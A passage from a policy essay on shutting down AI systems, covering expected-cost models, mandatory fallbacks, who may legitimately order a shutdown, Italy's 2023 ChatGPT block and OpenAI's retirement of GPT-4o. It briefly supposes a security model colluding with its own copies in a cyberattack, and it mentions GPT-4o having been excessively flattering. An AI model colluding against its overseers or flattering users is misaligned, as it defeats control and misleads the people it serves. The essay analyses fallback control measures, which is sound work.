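Practice of this kind is one way to maintain a fallback, which gives the government a third choice. Suppose p is 30% without a fallback, and maintaining one costs 10. Suppose also that the fallback halves p to 15%, because the staff who could take over are still there, and cuts C1 from 150 to 60. The total is then 10 + 0.05 × (0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 10,000) = 87.55, which is lower than 100 for dismantling now and 155.25 for waiting without a fallback.

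Nearly all of this gain comes from the lower chance of lock-in. A fallback that cut C1 to 60 but left p at 30% would bring the total to 162.10, which is worse than having no fallback. One that halved p but left C1 at 150 would bring the total to about 91. With these numbers, a backup that makes a shutdown smoother is worth paying for only if it also keeps the shutdown possible.

An informal proposal for mandatory safe fallbacks would have regulators require AI providers to build and test backups in advance, at their own expense, much as hospitals must have emergency generators. Providers have too little reason to do this unprompted, because they profit from normal operation while other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a model that guards company networks appears to be colluding with its own copies in a cyberattack. The provider would send its customers' requests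 to an older, weaker model that it trusts, using instructions it had already adapted for that model. It would also watch more closely for attempts to misuse the replacement, while the customers put human security experts on call. The newer model would return once engineers had found and fixed the fault. An infectious attack on the model's safeguards, or an ordinary bug, could trigger the same switch.

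The proposal is tentative and leaves hard questions open. A service that can be down for an hour needs a different backup from one that can be down for only seconds. The second service probably needs idle chips with the older model already loaded. After several years, the last model anyone fully trusts may be generations behind and too weak for the job. The proposal also doesn't cover copies running on servers outside the provider's control.

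Switching to an older AI model lets a provider stop a dangerous system in an emergency, but it may do little to prevent lock-in because customers remain as dependent on AI as before. It lowers C1 but might barely change p. Only a fallback that works without AI, using trained people or conventional software, greatly reduces that dependence.

Without a working fallback, a legal right to stop the system later may not be a real option in the economic sense. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, cites earlier work saying that a real option requires a credible right to make the later decision, a limit on possible losses and a meaningful decision to make. It also recommends small pilots in some circumstances, because a firm can learn how a system suits it before committing. The hospital, for example, could have run its system on two wards for a year.

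Governments could also limit how fast dependence grows. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, in which expanding a technology reveals its effects. They study a regulator facing a firm that knows more than it does and may care less about harm to others. In the worst case, no policy does better than a cap on how much the firm may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Among the policies that do equally well in the worst case, only this one never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, likewise find gradual adoption best when society can learn about the risks over time. But if people discover harms only by using a system, slow adoption delays the discovery, which favours faster adoption of systems they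 can easily give up.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can scale a technology back down, so their result helps assess systems that are still spreading, but not the removal of one that has already spread. They also write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal and caused no significant harm. But a good outcome doesn't show that the option to pause was not worth having, just as a house that never burns down doesn't show that its fire insurance was a mistake.

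### When the authority itself becomes permanent

To dismantle a system that millions use, a government needs an authority with the power to enter data centres and punish people who keep copies. Such powers can outlast their purpose, and proposals for an international halt have to address this objection in full. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the authority becomes permanent, with the same loss L of 10,000. This adds 100 to the expected loss from dismantling now, raising it to 200, so waiting, at 155.25, again has the lower expected loss.

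Some of the danger remains if the government waits, because it may have to create the same authority in five years. It would need to do so only if the system proved harmful and society could still act, and the chance of that is 3.5% without a fallback and 4.25% with one. The table includes this later risk.

| Choice, with p at 30% | Expected cost, authority always disbands | Expected cost, 1% chance it becomes permanent |
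|---|---|---|
| Dismantle now | 100 | 200 |
| Wait | 155.25 | 158.75 |
| Wait with a fallback | 87.55 | 91.80 |

A chance of about 0.6% would be enough to make waiting better than dismantling now. Hardly anyone could say whether the chance for a new agency is above or below that. It would depend on details such as whether the agency's powers expire by law and whether courts can review its orders.

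### What the sums cannot settle

Nobody can measure p or q. Sunstein uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Insurers know how often houses burn, but no society has yet become locked in through AI, so there are no past cases to count. With p at 30% and no danger from the authority, dismantling now beats plain waiting only if q is above about 3.2%. Under those assumptions, someone who puts q at 2% would advise waiting, someone who puts it at 5% would advise dismantling now, and neither could prove the other wrong. Both may also have a stake in the answer, since a developer gains from a low estimate and an agency that wants new powers gains from a high one.

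They could still agree on the fallback. With the other numbers unchanged, it has the lowest expected loss of the three choices for any q between roughly 0.6% and 5.8%. The model is probably most useful for finding choices that people can agree on even when they disagree about the odds. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit has a similar appeal, but their guarantee applies to uncertainty about what the firm knows and what motivates it. The regulator in their model still starts from a definite probability that the technology is good.

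L is a bigger problem than the probabilities. If it is raised from 10,000 to 10 million, as someone considering the whole future of humanity might do, dismantling now beats plain waiting once p exceeds about 1 in 5,400. C0 then hardly matters, and the same reasoning would justify dismantling nearly any system that someone could link to a permanent loss with a plausible story. Discounting can shift the answer just as far toward waiting. If the loss of 10,000 lies a century ahead and the government discounts it at 3% a year, it shrinks to about 520. Waiting then costs around 13, even with p at 30%.

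The enforcement authority makes a huge L even less helpful. With L at 1 million, the expected loss is 10,100 from dismantling now and about 15,000 from waiting, so the formula again favours dismantling. Ordinary losses now barely affect the result, which depends on comparing a 1% chance that the authority becomes permanent with a 1.5% chance that a harmful system does. Both figures are guesses. Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle* argues that a rule of avoiding every possible catastrophe forbids all available steps, including doing nothing. His essay on irreversible harm adds that some losses differ in kind from money without being infinitely large. People do not value an extinct species the way they value money. A people's ability to change its rulers is presumably similar, and anyone who enters it as 10,000 against a hospital's 100 has already made the moral judgement that seemed to come from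 the formula.

Finally, a single total does not show how the burden of a shutdown is distributed. A C0 of 100 might be a small charge on every resident of a city or the deaths of several stroke patients, and the formula treats the two alike. The people who bear the burden are alive now, while many of those who would gain from avoiding lock-in have not been born. A government can share some of the burden, for example by paying for extra radiologists while the hospital gives up its system, but it cannot compensate patients who die. Even if the calculation clearly favours a shutdown, it does not follow that those patients have to accept it, or that the person who did the calculation may order it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic deliberation to decide where their limits should lie and who should set them.

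## Who has the right to decide: law, votes and consent

Suppose a country votes in a referendum to shut down an AI system that hospitals in ten other countries use to sort emergency patients. The company that runs the system has its data centres in the voting country, so the system will stop everywhere at once. The voters fear permanent dependence, and they may have judged that risk correctly. Of the 20 million people who voted, 12 million were in favour. The ten other countries have 50 million voters, 40 million of whom would have voted against the shutdown if they had been given a vote.

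In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic turn off two models, and British users lost access without warning, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. Whether such an order is legitimate depends on where the right to give it comes from, and people disagree about that.

### What the law allows

The minister who signs the order can cite a statute. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber called this legal authority. People obey because the order comes from an office with properly enacted powers, whatever they think of the person who holds it. It is therefore clear whom the company has to obey, and anyone can check whether the minister had the power to give the order. The order in the example is lawful if the home country's statute covers the company. The laws of the ten other countries give their patients little protection, because they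 bind the hospitals but not a foreign government.

But a law can grant power so broadly that it gives no guidance on when to use it. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein made this criticism of the order to Anthropic, which relied on export control law. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argues that the US government has enormous power to treat frontier AI as a national-security asset, but no coherent framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. British law is no clearer. Mondaq notes that the Export Control Act 2002 never mentions AI, although it may cover AI systems as goods with both civilian and military uses. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises lawmakers' proposals for kill switches for leaving unclear who would use them, on what, and when.

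Legality is a minimum condition for a justified shutdown. If a statute let a minister stop any AI system for any reason, every shutdown the minister ordered would be legal, but the statute would not justify any of them. Courts can narrow such a power by asking whether a shutdown is necessary and proportionate, although a patient abroad who depends on the system may have no right to bring a case. Legality shows that the official was entitled to act, but not that the patients have a reason to accept the result.

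### Whose votes count

The referendum may provide such a reason, at least within the country that held it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to defend democracy, by its results or by something inherent in the method, such as its fairness when people disagree. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (Stilz, 2024) sets out a version of the fairness argument in which denying people a vote marks them as inferior. On either defence, the 12 million have a good claim to bind the 8 million who lost, but it is much harder to see why they may bind 50 million people who had no vote.

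An appeal to democracy cannot settle who has the right to decide, because an electorate must be defined before it can vote. *Who Should Decide?* (Valentini, 2024) argues that people value democratic procedures for the sake of other things, such as equality, stability and respect for rights. We should therefore ask which division of power serves those values in a given case, and it will not always involve a vote.

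Many philosophers have nonetheless looked for a general rule. One candidate, the all-affected principle, would give a say to everyone a decision affects. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim in Justinian's Roman law code and, in its modern form, to the American political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle available, but he saw that it might extend the vote to people in other countries. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

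Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, accepts that conclusion. We cannot know whom a decision will affect until it is made, and the outcome depends on who may vote. To avoid this circularity, Goodin would include everyone the decision might possibly affect, which in practice means giving everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on nearly everything. He offers a more practical version in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024). He argues that neighbours used to share a government because they dealt with each other often, deeply, on many matters and with near certainty. Where people now deal with foreigners in this way, the same reasoning supports giving those foreigners votes, perhaps only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them. Patients in the ten countries would then vote on AI shutdowns in the home country, but not on its schools.

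With everyone voting, the referendum fails by 48 million to 22 million. The principle can also exclude voters, since in its usual form only those affected get a say. If the home country's hospitals never used the system, many of the 12 million might have a weaker claim to vote than the patients they cut off.

The all-subjected principle would produce a different electorate, because it gives a say to those whom a government coerces or commands. The shutdown order commands the company, while the foreign hospitals lose a service, so only the home country's people would vote. If the law also punished anyone, anywhere, who kept a copy of the software, hospital managers abroad would be subject to it and entitled to a vote. Goodin points out that laws applying to foreigners abroad are common, since states claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism abroad.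 It is odd that a patient's claim to be heard should depend on whether the law contains a clause about copies.

Critics offer simple counterexamples to both principles. Valentini and Stilz both use one from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in which four men propose to the same woman. Her choice affects all four deeply, but none of them should get a vote on it. Stilz adds that Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016. If they had all voted on admissions, they would have outnumbered the staff and students and presumably voted to admit themselves. Against the all-subjected principle, Valentini observes that she may keep an intruder out of her flat, by force if necessary, without giving the intruder a vote.

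Stilz concludes that people affected by a decision have a claim to have their interests weighed, but not always a claim to vote on it. In her hypothetical case, factories in Peru pollute Bolivia's air, and in a joint election 30 million Peruvians who want to protect jobs outvote 10 million Bolivians. A commission that heard both sides and allowed appeals might treat the Bolivians more fairly.

The hospital example has the same problem if the system has a second use. Suppose it also directs the home country's automated police, and 12 million people want to stop it for that reason. The joint vote is still 48 million to 22 million in favor of keeping the system, so foreigners who want good hospitals would force the home country to live under police that most of its voters fear. Weighting votes by how much is at stake could help. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby) discusses several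 ways to do this, including giving everyone the same total voting power and letting them use more of it on the decisions they care about most. In the example, each vote in the home country would have to count more than seven and a half times as much as a foreign one to change the outcome. Nobody could say whether that is the right weight, because a healthy foreigner with little at stake in the hospitals could suddenly need them after a stroke.

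Stilz thinks that groups, like individuals, are entitled to make some decisions on their own. The Navajo Nation, for example, may choose the language of its schools even though the choice affects textbook sellers elsewhere. Even in these decisions, a group may not seriously harm outsiders. The home country can therefore remove the system from its own police stations without asking anyone. But if it turns the system off in other people's hospitals, the patients have at least a claim to a hearing and an appeal. I think this is more defensible than giving them either a vote or no say at all.

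There is also a practical reason to hear them, since people who are shut out of a decision may resort to force. Fung and Gray recall a Neal Stephenson novel in which a Texan billionaire starts cooling the planet by himself, and foreign governments whose weather gets worse send spies and soldiers because they have no other way to be heard.

Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that there is no limit in principle to who may vote, but that the logic of democracy limits what they may vote on.

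### Judging by results

Instrumentalists hold that political power is justified by what it achieves. Arneson (2004), in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, applies this test even to the choice between democracy and autocracy. He thinks the evidence favours democracy as a way to reach just decisions, but that this is uncertain and depends on circumstances. On this view, the referendum on the shutdown was right if it averted enough harm, and a decree with the same effect would have been just as good.

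Estlund supposes that some people are better at political decisions than others, and asks how firmly we should insist on equal votes if giving those people more power would produce profoundly better results. For AI shutdowns, it is hard to identify who those people are. If a minister and a hospital director disagree about the odds of lock-in, each will believe that their own decision would lead to better results, and no record of past cases can show which of them is the better judge.

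An instrumentalist can reply that we should judge institutions by their results over many decisions, not by the result of each order. If everyone who felt sure of a danger could shut down AI systems that foreign hospitals depend on, the most alarmed person would usually act first, and would often be wrong. Procedures that make officials listen and let others correct them should therefore also produce better results. This is a good reply, but it means instrumentalism gives hardly any support to someone who skips the procedures because the cause is urgent.

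### Consent and reliance

John Locke argued in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that nobody has political power over free people without their consent. He added that people can consent tacitly, even by travelling on a country's roads. Express consent is easier to find for an AI service, because a customer such as a hospital signs a contract. If the contract lets the supplier end the service with six months' notice, the hospital has little ground to complain when the supplier does so. But the hospital's patients did not sign the contract, and those who arrived unconscious could not have consented even tacitly.

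A strict rule of consent would make the referendum illegitimate if even one patient objected. It would also have allowed one patient to stop the hospital from installing the system. Nobody could then start or shut down a service that many people share.

This also helps supporters of a shutdown, because most people never agreed to depend on AI either. Managers bought the system and dismissed the radiologists without asking the 50 million. More generally, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders told a Washington forum in September 2026 that the public had had "virtually no input" into the changes AI is bringing. Nor do people consent merely by continuing to use a service, since a patient whose hospital no longer has radiologists has little choice. David Hume made a similar argument against Locke in *Of the Original Contract*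 (1748). He compared the poor, who cannot afford to leave their country, to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can escape the captain's rule only by jumping into the sea.

This symmetry argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that the public has accepted the status quo, but it doesn't give anyone the right to order a shutdown. If a company was wrong to make people dependent on its AI system without asking them, a government that cuts them off without asking them may be committing a second wrong.

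The best reply to the argument is that people have arranged their lives around the service. Valentini, an Italian who lived in Britain until the end of 2020, examines why being excluded from the Brexit referendum troubled her more than being excluded from the 2016 US presidential election, although she thought the American result mattered more to her. One reason she gives is practical, since Britain could easily have let long-term residents vote, while America could not have let the whole world vote. The other is that she had moved to Britain on the understanding that her rights as an EU citizen were secure, and British voters changed those terms without her. Hospitals that laid off their radiologists because they trusted the supplier could make the same complaint, as could patients who moved near a hospital for its stroke unit.

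She anticipates the objection that the terms may never have changed, because EU countries had always been free to leave. A supplier whose contract has a termination clause could make the same argument. It would be a fair answer to a hospital's lawyers, but patients never saw the contract, so it is a poor answer to them.

Reliance therefore makes stopping a service different from never having started it, but reliance should not always prevail. If it did, a company could earn a permanent right to operate by making people dependent as fast as possible, and the lock-in that worried the voters would become the reason to keep the service running. People who relied on a service in good faith have a strong claim to notice, help with the transition and a substitute, but a much weaker claim to keep the service for ever.

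Suppose the home country gives two years' notice and pays to retrain radiologists in all ten countries. This doesn't increase its legal power. Fewer patients die, so an instrumentalist may now support the shutdown, and the hospitals' complaint about reliance is much weaker. Foreign voters might still reject the plan, and a patient who prefers the AI system still hasn't consented. If a court later finds that the minister exceeded the statute, the order loses its legal basis, but its effects on patients don't change.

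### People not yet born

Nobody can ask the people who will live with the decision in a century. On 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not burden the next. From mortality tables he estimated that half of all living adults would be dead within about 19 years, and he concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that time. He thought a power of repeal was not enough, because factions capture legislatures and other obstacles stop majorities from repealing laws. Later writers on lock-in similarly argue that having the power to abandon a technology is not enough when powerful groups defend it.

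Madison replied in February 1790 that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that the living owe something for the improvements. He added that laws that kept expiring would unsettle property and invite disorder. He thought that if people leave a law in force, we can assume they consent to it.

Jefferson's remedy would work only partly for AI. A licence to run hospital software can expire after 19 years, but the hospital would still lack the radiologists that the software replaced. Dependence is more like the public debts that also worried Jefferson, because one generation enjoys the savings and the next pays to rebuild the skills. Dismantling the systems also binds later generations, who may inherit worse medicine and have to reinvent the discarded technology. Keeping people trained to take over from AI leaves later generations the most choice, but people alive now have to pay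 for it.

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that future people pose no problem for the all-affected principle, because we cannot affect people who live several generations after us. One familiar argument for views of this kind is that large policies change who meets whom, and so which children are born, so a person born under a policy is not worse off than they would have been without it. Even if that is right, it does not apply to today's children, who will be many of the people bound by a lock-in that arrives within 20 years.

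The philosophers Jacob Barrett and Andreas Schmidt ask in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* whether institutions should give significant weight to their effects on the very distant future. Doing so may mean overruling living voters for the sake of people who don't exist yet, which seems to conflict with legitimacy and democracy, but Barrett and Schmidt find the conflict less clear-cut on closer inspection.

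Valentini distinguishes between who should decide, how they should do it and what they should choose. The interests of future people bear on what to choose, and decision-makers should have to consider them, but these interests don't give anyone the right to decide. A company that wants its system to run for ever and an activist who wants to destroy it could both claim to speak for the unborn, who can't contradict either of them.

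### What the polls of 2026 show

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue, and 22% did not know. Common Dreams reports that the question was about "more advanced AI models". Donald Trump's 2024 voters were almost evenly split, with 44% for a pause and 40% against, while people on the left favoured a pause by 58% to 28%.

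Public First asked the same question in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, with more than 2,000 people in each country. The Ukrainian site Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 45.1% and 50.8% of respondents in each of the six countries supported a pause, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. In its paraphrase, respondents chose between pausing further development because AI is already advanced enough and continuing work on more powerful models because of the great benefits expected from it.

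Polls give different impressions of public opinion on AI when their questions differ slightly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov poll of 2,051 US adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents preferred to slow it down, and most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on a poll about speed by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In that poll, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

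None of these results authorises a particular shutdown. The reported answers do not concern a named system, a length of time or what people would lose. Someone who wants a pause in building more advanced models may be happy with the system in the local hospital, and someone who supports a pause in general might well refuse one that closed a stroke unit for a month. The American figure of 48% is also short of a majority, and it may partly reflect temporary alarm, because the poll took place just after current and former Anthropic employees had made headlines by warning that AI could kill everyone.

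A better-worded poll would not solve this. Survey respondents don't have to hear the other side, and nobody can vote them out if patients die. The polls do show that politicians who take up the question are responding to a widespread concern, and that companies cannot claim the public is content with the pace.

### Six questions about any shutdown

No single ground of legitimacy is convincing in every case, but together they identify facts that anyone can check. An emergency may excuse short notice or a missing hearing, which makes it more important that someone independent examines the order soon afterwards.

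1. Who decided, and under what authority? A good answer names an office and the statute, contract or court order that gave it the power. A general duty to keep people safe is too vague.

2. Were those who bore the cost heard? In the example, the home government would have had to take evidence from foreign hospitals and patients before the referendum, and to answer it.

3. How much notice did they get? The right length depends on how long it takes to build a substitute, which may be an afternoon for a chatbot and years for a team of radiologists.

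4. Was there a fallback? It has to be ready on the day, and it has to be free of the fault that led to the shutdown.

5. Could an independent body review the decision? A court or commission qualifies if it neither gave the order nor gains from it, and if the people who lost the service can apply to it.

6. Could anyone reverse it? This covers both the system, which engineers may be able to restart, and the harm, which for some patients is permanent.

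## Sudden withdrawal of a product: Italy's ChatGPT block and the end of GPT-4o

On 30 March 2023, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, signed an order that cut off ChatGPT across Italy within two days. The chatbot was four months old, and Italy had no law on AI. The order relied on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Il Foglio (2023) interpreted it as a reminder that AI was already subject to rules. OpenAI needed no legal power of this kind to withdraw its own model GPT-4o, which it did first in August 2025 and then permanently in February 2026.

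### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Ten days before the order, a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, as the Italian news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision that recounts the affair, lists two more complaints: ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

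The order provisionally restricted OpenAI's processing of Italian users' personal data, with immediate effect, and gave the company 20 days to respond. It did not require OpenAI to switch anything off, but a chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI itself therefore blocked users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

The president had acted alone under an urgent procedure. Il Foglio explained that the order would lapse unless the authority's four-member board confirmed it within a month. The board confirmed it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The authority then announced in the press release *ChatGPT* that it would suspend the restriction if OpenAI made certain changes by 30 April. The company had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to the use of that data for training,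 and ask Italian users their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks.

The legal case lasted much longer. In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The Court of Rome suspended that decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the rules, according to *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) by the law firm ADVANT Nctm.

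The judgment concerned the fine and came almost three years after the block. Even the court's provisional suspension of the fine came more than four months after the date of the decision to impose it. A court this slow can correct a fine, but it cannot restore a service in time for people who need it immediately. The only quick check on the block was the board's vote nine days later, and the board was part of the authority that had imposed the block.

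### What the block did to programmers

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block as a natural experiment. They studied GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code, because it records every public action with a time stamp. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in Italy with the change over the same days in countries that kept ChatGPT. If the two changes would have been the same without the block, the difference between them is the block's effect.

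*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Its main measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program that others can download. In the first two working days of the block, the chance of a release fell by about 50% among users who listed an employer or other organisation. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the days that followed.

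Releases are rare, so the halving of output involved few people. On an average day, about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. The sample contained roughly 960 such users in Italy, so about a dozen fewer people published a release each day. Total activity did not change significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no clear effect on any measure.

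Many Italians quickly looked for ways around the block. On Monday 3 April, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a scale where 100 marks the peak. Over the week they averaged about 21 points above the level that Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated from other EU countries. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to an anonymous network, rose by almost 10%. The researchers suspected that programmers lost time looking for these workarounds.

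Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced their earlier paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. They followed 36,358 users and added Spain to the comparison group. They found no significant effect on output overall, although Italian users closed fewer issues (bug reports and other tasks to be done).

Less experienced users did more during the block. On a given day, about 23% of them recorded some productive action, and the block raised that share by about 2 percentage points over four working days. In the first two days, the increase was about 10%. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed. Experienced users closed fewer issues, but this result is statistically weak.

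The studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. The 2023 paper's main result is about releases, while the later one counts any day on which a user contributed code, closed an issue, closed a proposed change or published a release. A programmer who postponed a release but kept writing code would count as a loss in the first study but possibly not in the second. The first paper separated users by whether they listed an organisation, and the second by whether they had opened their account before 2017, a crude measure of experience. The second also covered four working days instead of two. It allowed for different trends in Italy and elsewhere, and would otherwise have found a significant overall increase in output.

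The results are closer than the headlines suggest. Neither study found a significant fall in total activity, and in the first, the drop in releases was clearest among people with older accounts. But because the choice of measure can turn a loss into a gain, these results are a poor basis for any general figure. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of software developers, estimates that productivity fell 8.7% immediately after the block.

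Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners did better without ChatGPT because it had been giving them wrong answers that they failed to notice. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions contained errors. They also say that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. Either way, a block today would probably not help beginners as it did in 2023, because today's models are much better at programming.

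### The two removals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's standard model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model for most users. After protests, the company restored it within days for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) said that some of them had needed more time to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

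Even after GPT-4o returned to the menu, users who selected it could be switched to another model. In late September, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could do this in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts this among the disputes that kept the protest going.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, and that newer models had taken on the qualities people missed. That percentage understates demand, because only paying subscribers could select older models (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026). If ChatGPT had 500 million users on a given day, 0.1% would be 500,000 people.

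Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o for longer, until 3 April, inside their own customised chatbots, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still reach a version of it through the API, the interface that lets other software use OpenAI's models. But Wu notes that OpenAI removed the later ChatGPT version from the API on 17 February, and that the newest version left there dated from November 2024, so someone who had grown used to GPT-4o in 2025 could not get quite the same model back.

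### What the protesters said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the first protest through 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, published by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and classified every post. About 13% described practical dependence, for instance because a user had built a workflow around the model, about 27% described emotional attachment, and about 6% described both.

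One user who ran a creative business wrote that losing the model "without prior notice is a huge blow to business". Others mourned the model as a friend, and some had named their version of it. Similar messages appeared in Japanese. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a user who had cried all morning and begged for the option to choose the earlier model again.

Losing the choice seems to have angered people separately from losing the model. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also appealed to users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 such posts. Posts that complained about choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or talk of friendship. Lai treats these findings as associations, since the same people may be inclined to write about both choice and rights.

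Wu followed the protest for longer, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. An OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them using written rules. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, about 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 28% said nothing else was equivalent, and 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared history of working together. Posting peaked around the final retirement, so two weeks' notice had not calmed the people who cared most.

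Only 2.3% of the posts that the model could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Wu takes this as a sign that users doubted whether any replacement could work. But the hashtag drew people who wanted to keep GPT-4o, and users who had happily switched had little reason to post under it. Both studies show what committed protesters felt they had lost, but they can't show how many of ChatGPT's users felt the same.

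It is also unclear whether all of this loss was harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it later presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. A person who had come to depend on a flattering chatbot could find losing it painful and still be better off. However, OpenAI had an interest in presenting the change as healthy, and the posts are not enough to show whether it was.

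### A regulator and a company

The Garante had to name an article of the GDPR, state its objections and have the order confirmed. OpenAI could answer them, meet the conditions and resume service, and it could later challenge the fine in court. These safeguards mainly protected OpenAI. A programmer in Milan who relied on ChatGPT had no comparable role in the proceedings, although the order was meant to protect users like him.

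OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o was a business decision. The company's duties came mainly from its terms of service and general consumer law, and it did not have to convince any outside body that removing the model was necessary. Subscribers had accepted those terms, but that is weak evidence that they agreed to lose this model. The decision also affected users worldwide, while the Italian order applied only in Italy.

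Because the block applied only in Italy, Italians could get around it with a VPN at home, although many employers forbade VPNs on work devices. They could also use other tools, including GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology and kept working. A VPN could not bring back GPT-4o, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model itself. Users could cancel their subscriptions, switch to another model, pay for the API or protest. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and protesting "voice". Lai thinks many chose voice because they believed that the companion they knew could exist only on OpenAI's service.

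OpenAI gave way to protests over GPT-4o in August 2025 but not in February 2026, although the second wave was larger. In the six months between, OpenAI had made newer models more like GPT-4o, and most use had moved to GPT-5.2. This period worked much like a phase-out, even though the formal notice lasted only two weeks. Fewer people would be hurt by the withdrawal, so OpenAI faced less commercial pressure to give way again.

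A company can respond to its customers' complaints, but it can also stop doing so whenever it likes. If those users had depended on GPT-4o for medical care, their safety would have depended on whether their complaints threatened OpenAI's revenue. The Italian procedure was better in this respect because it set public conditions and a deadline for OpenAI to meet them. But it gave users no notice, and the GDPR complaints about training data and false answers were hardly urgent enough to rule out a week's warning. The lack of age checks was a stronger reason to act quickly.

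### Estimating the harm when no substitute exists

Suddenly stopping an AI system that has no working substitute would almost certainly do more harm than the withdrawals of ChatGPT in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025. Neither product was AI-mediated infrastructure in the strict sense. Programmers had managed without ChatGPT five months before Italy's block, and GPT-4o's users could open a newer model in the same window. Some of them felt they had lost something irreplaceable, but the service itself continued.

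The Italian figures probably understate even the effect of losing ChatGPT, because some of the people who were supposedly blocked kept using it. Suppose losing access cuts a programmer's output by 10%, but 40% of programmers get round the block and lose no output. The measured fall would be only 6%. When a supplier shuts down a model everywhere, nobody in a hospital that relied on it can get round the shutdown, so every department that used it bears the full loss.

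The effect of a withdrawal also depends on whether the work can wait. A programmer who misses a release on Monday can publish it on Wednesday, so a study that covers the whole week may find almost no effect, but a stroke scan cannot wait two days. The gain among less experienced programmers also depended on their being able to do the work themselves, so a hospital that has dismissed its radiologists could not expect a similar gain.

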